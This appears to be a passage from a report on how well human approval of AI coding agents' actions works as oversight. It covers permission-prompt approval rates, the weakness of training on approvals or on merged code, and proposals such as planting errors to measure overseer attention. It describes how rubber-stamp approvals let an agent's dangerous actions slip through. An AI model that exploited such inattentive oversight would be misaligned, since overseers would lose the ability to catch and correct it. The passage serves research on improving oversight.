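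This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the approval figures from earlier sections make its first step plausible. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. If people approve harmless actions about 97% of the time, an approval is only about 1.12 times (0.97 / 0.864) as likely for a harmless action as for a dangerous one. A refusal is about 4.5 times (0.136 / 0.03) as likely for a dangerous action as for a harmless one. One refusal is therefore about as strong evidence that an action is dangerous as 13 approvals are that it is harmless.

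Fine-tuning only on approved actions would therefore do very little to reduce danger. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, about 0.9% of the approved ones are too. This is only a rough guide because the two approval rates come from different groups of people, but real users would have to review actions far more carefully for their approvals to be a good filter.

Outcomes such as merged or surviving code have the same weakness. Projects merge some of the agents' work without any recorded human review, as the section on code review described, so code can survive either because someone judged it to be good or because nobody checked it.

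Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to check whether overseers are paying attention. A company could plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many of them overseers catch. It could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether the agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its users tire. Developers could then give less weight to approvals from people who had just missed a planted error. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees.

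Researchers could test the feedback loop directly by training two copies of an agent on approvals of the same actions. One copy's approvals would come from rested people who saw a few prompts each, and the other's from people near the end of a long session. The researchers could then compare how often each copy attempts something dangerous and how often new overseers catch it.
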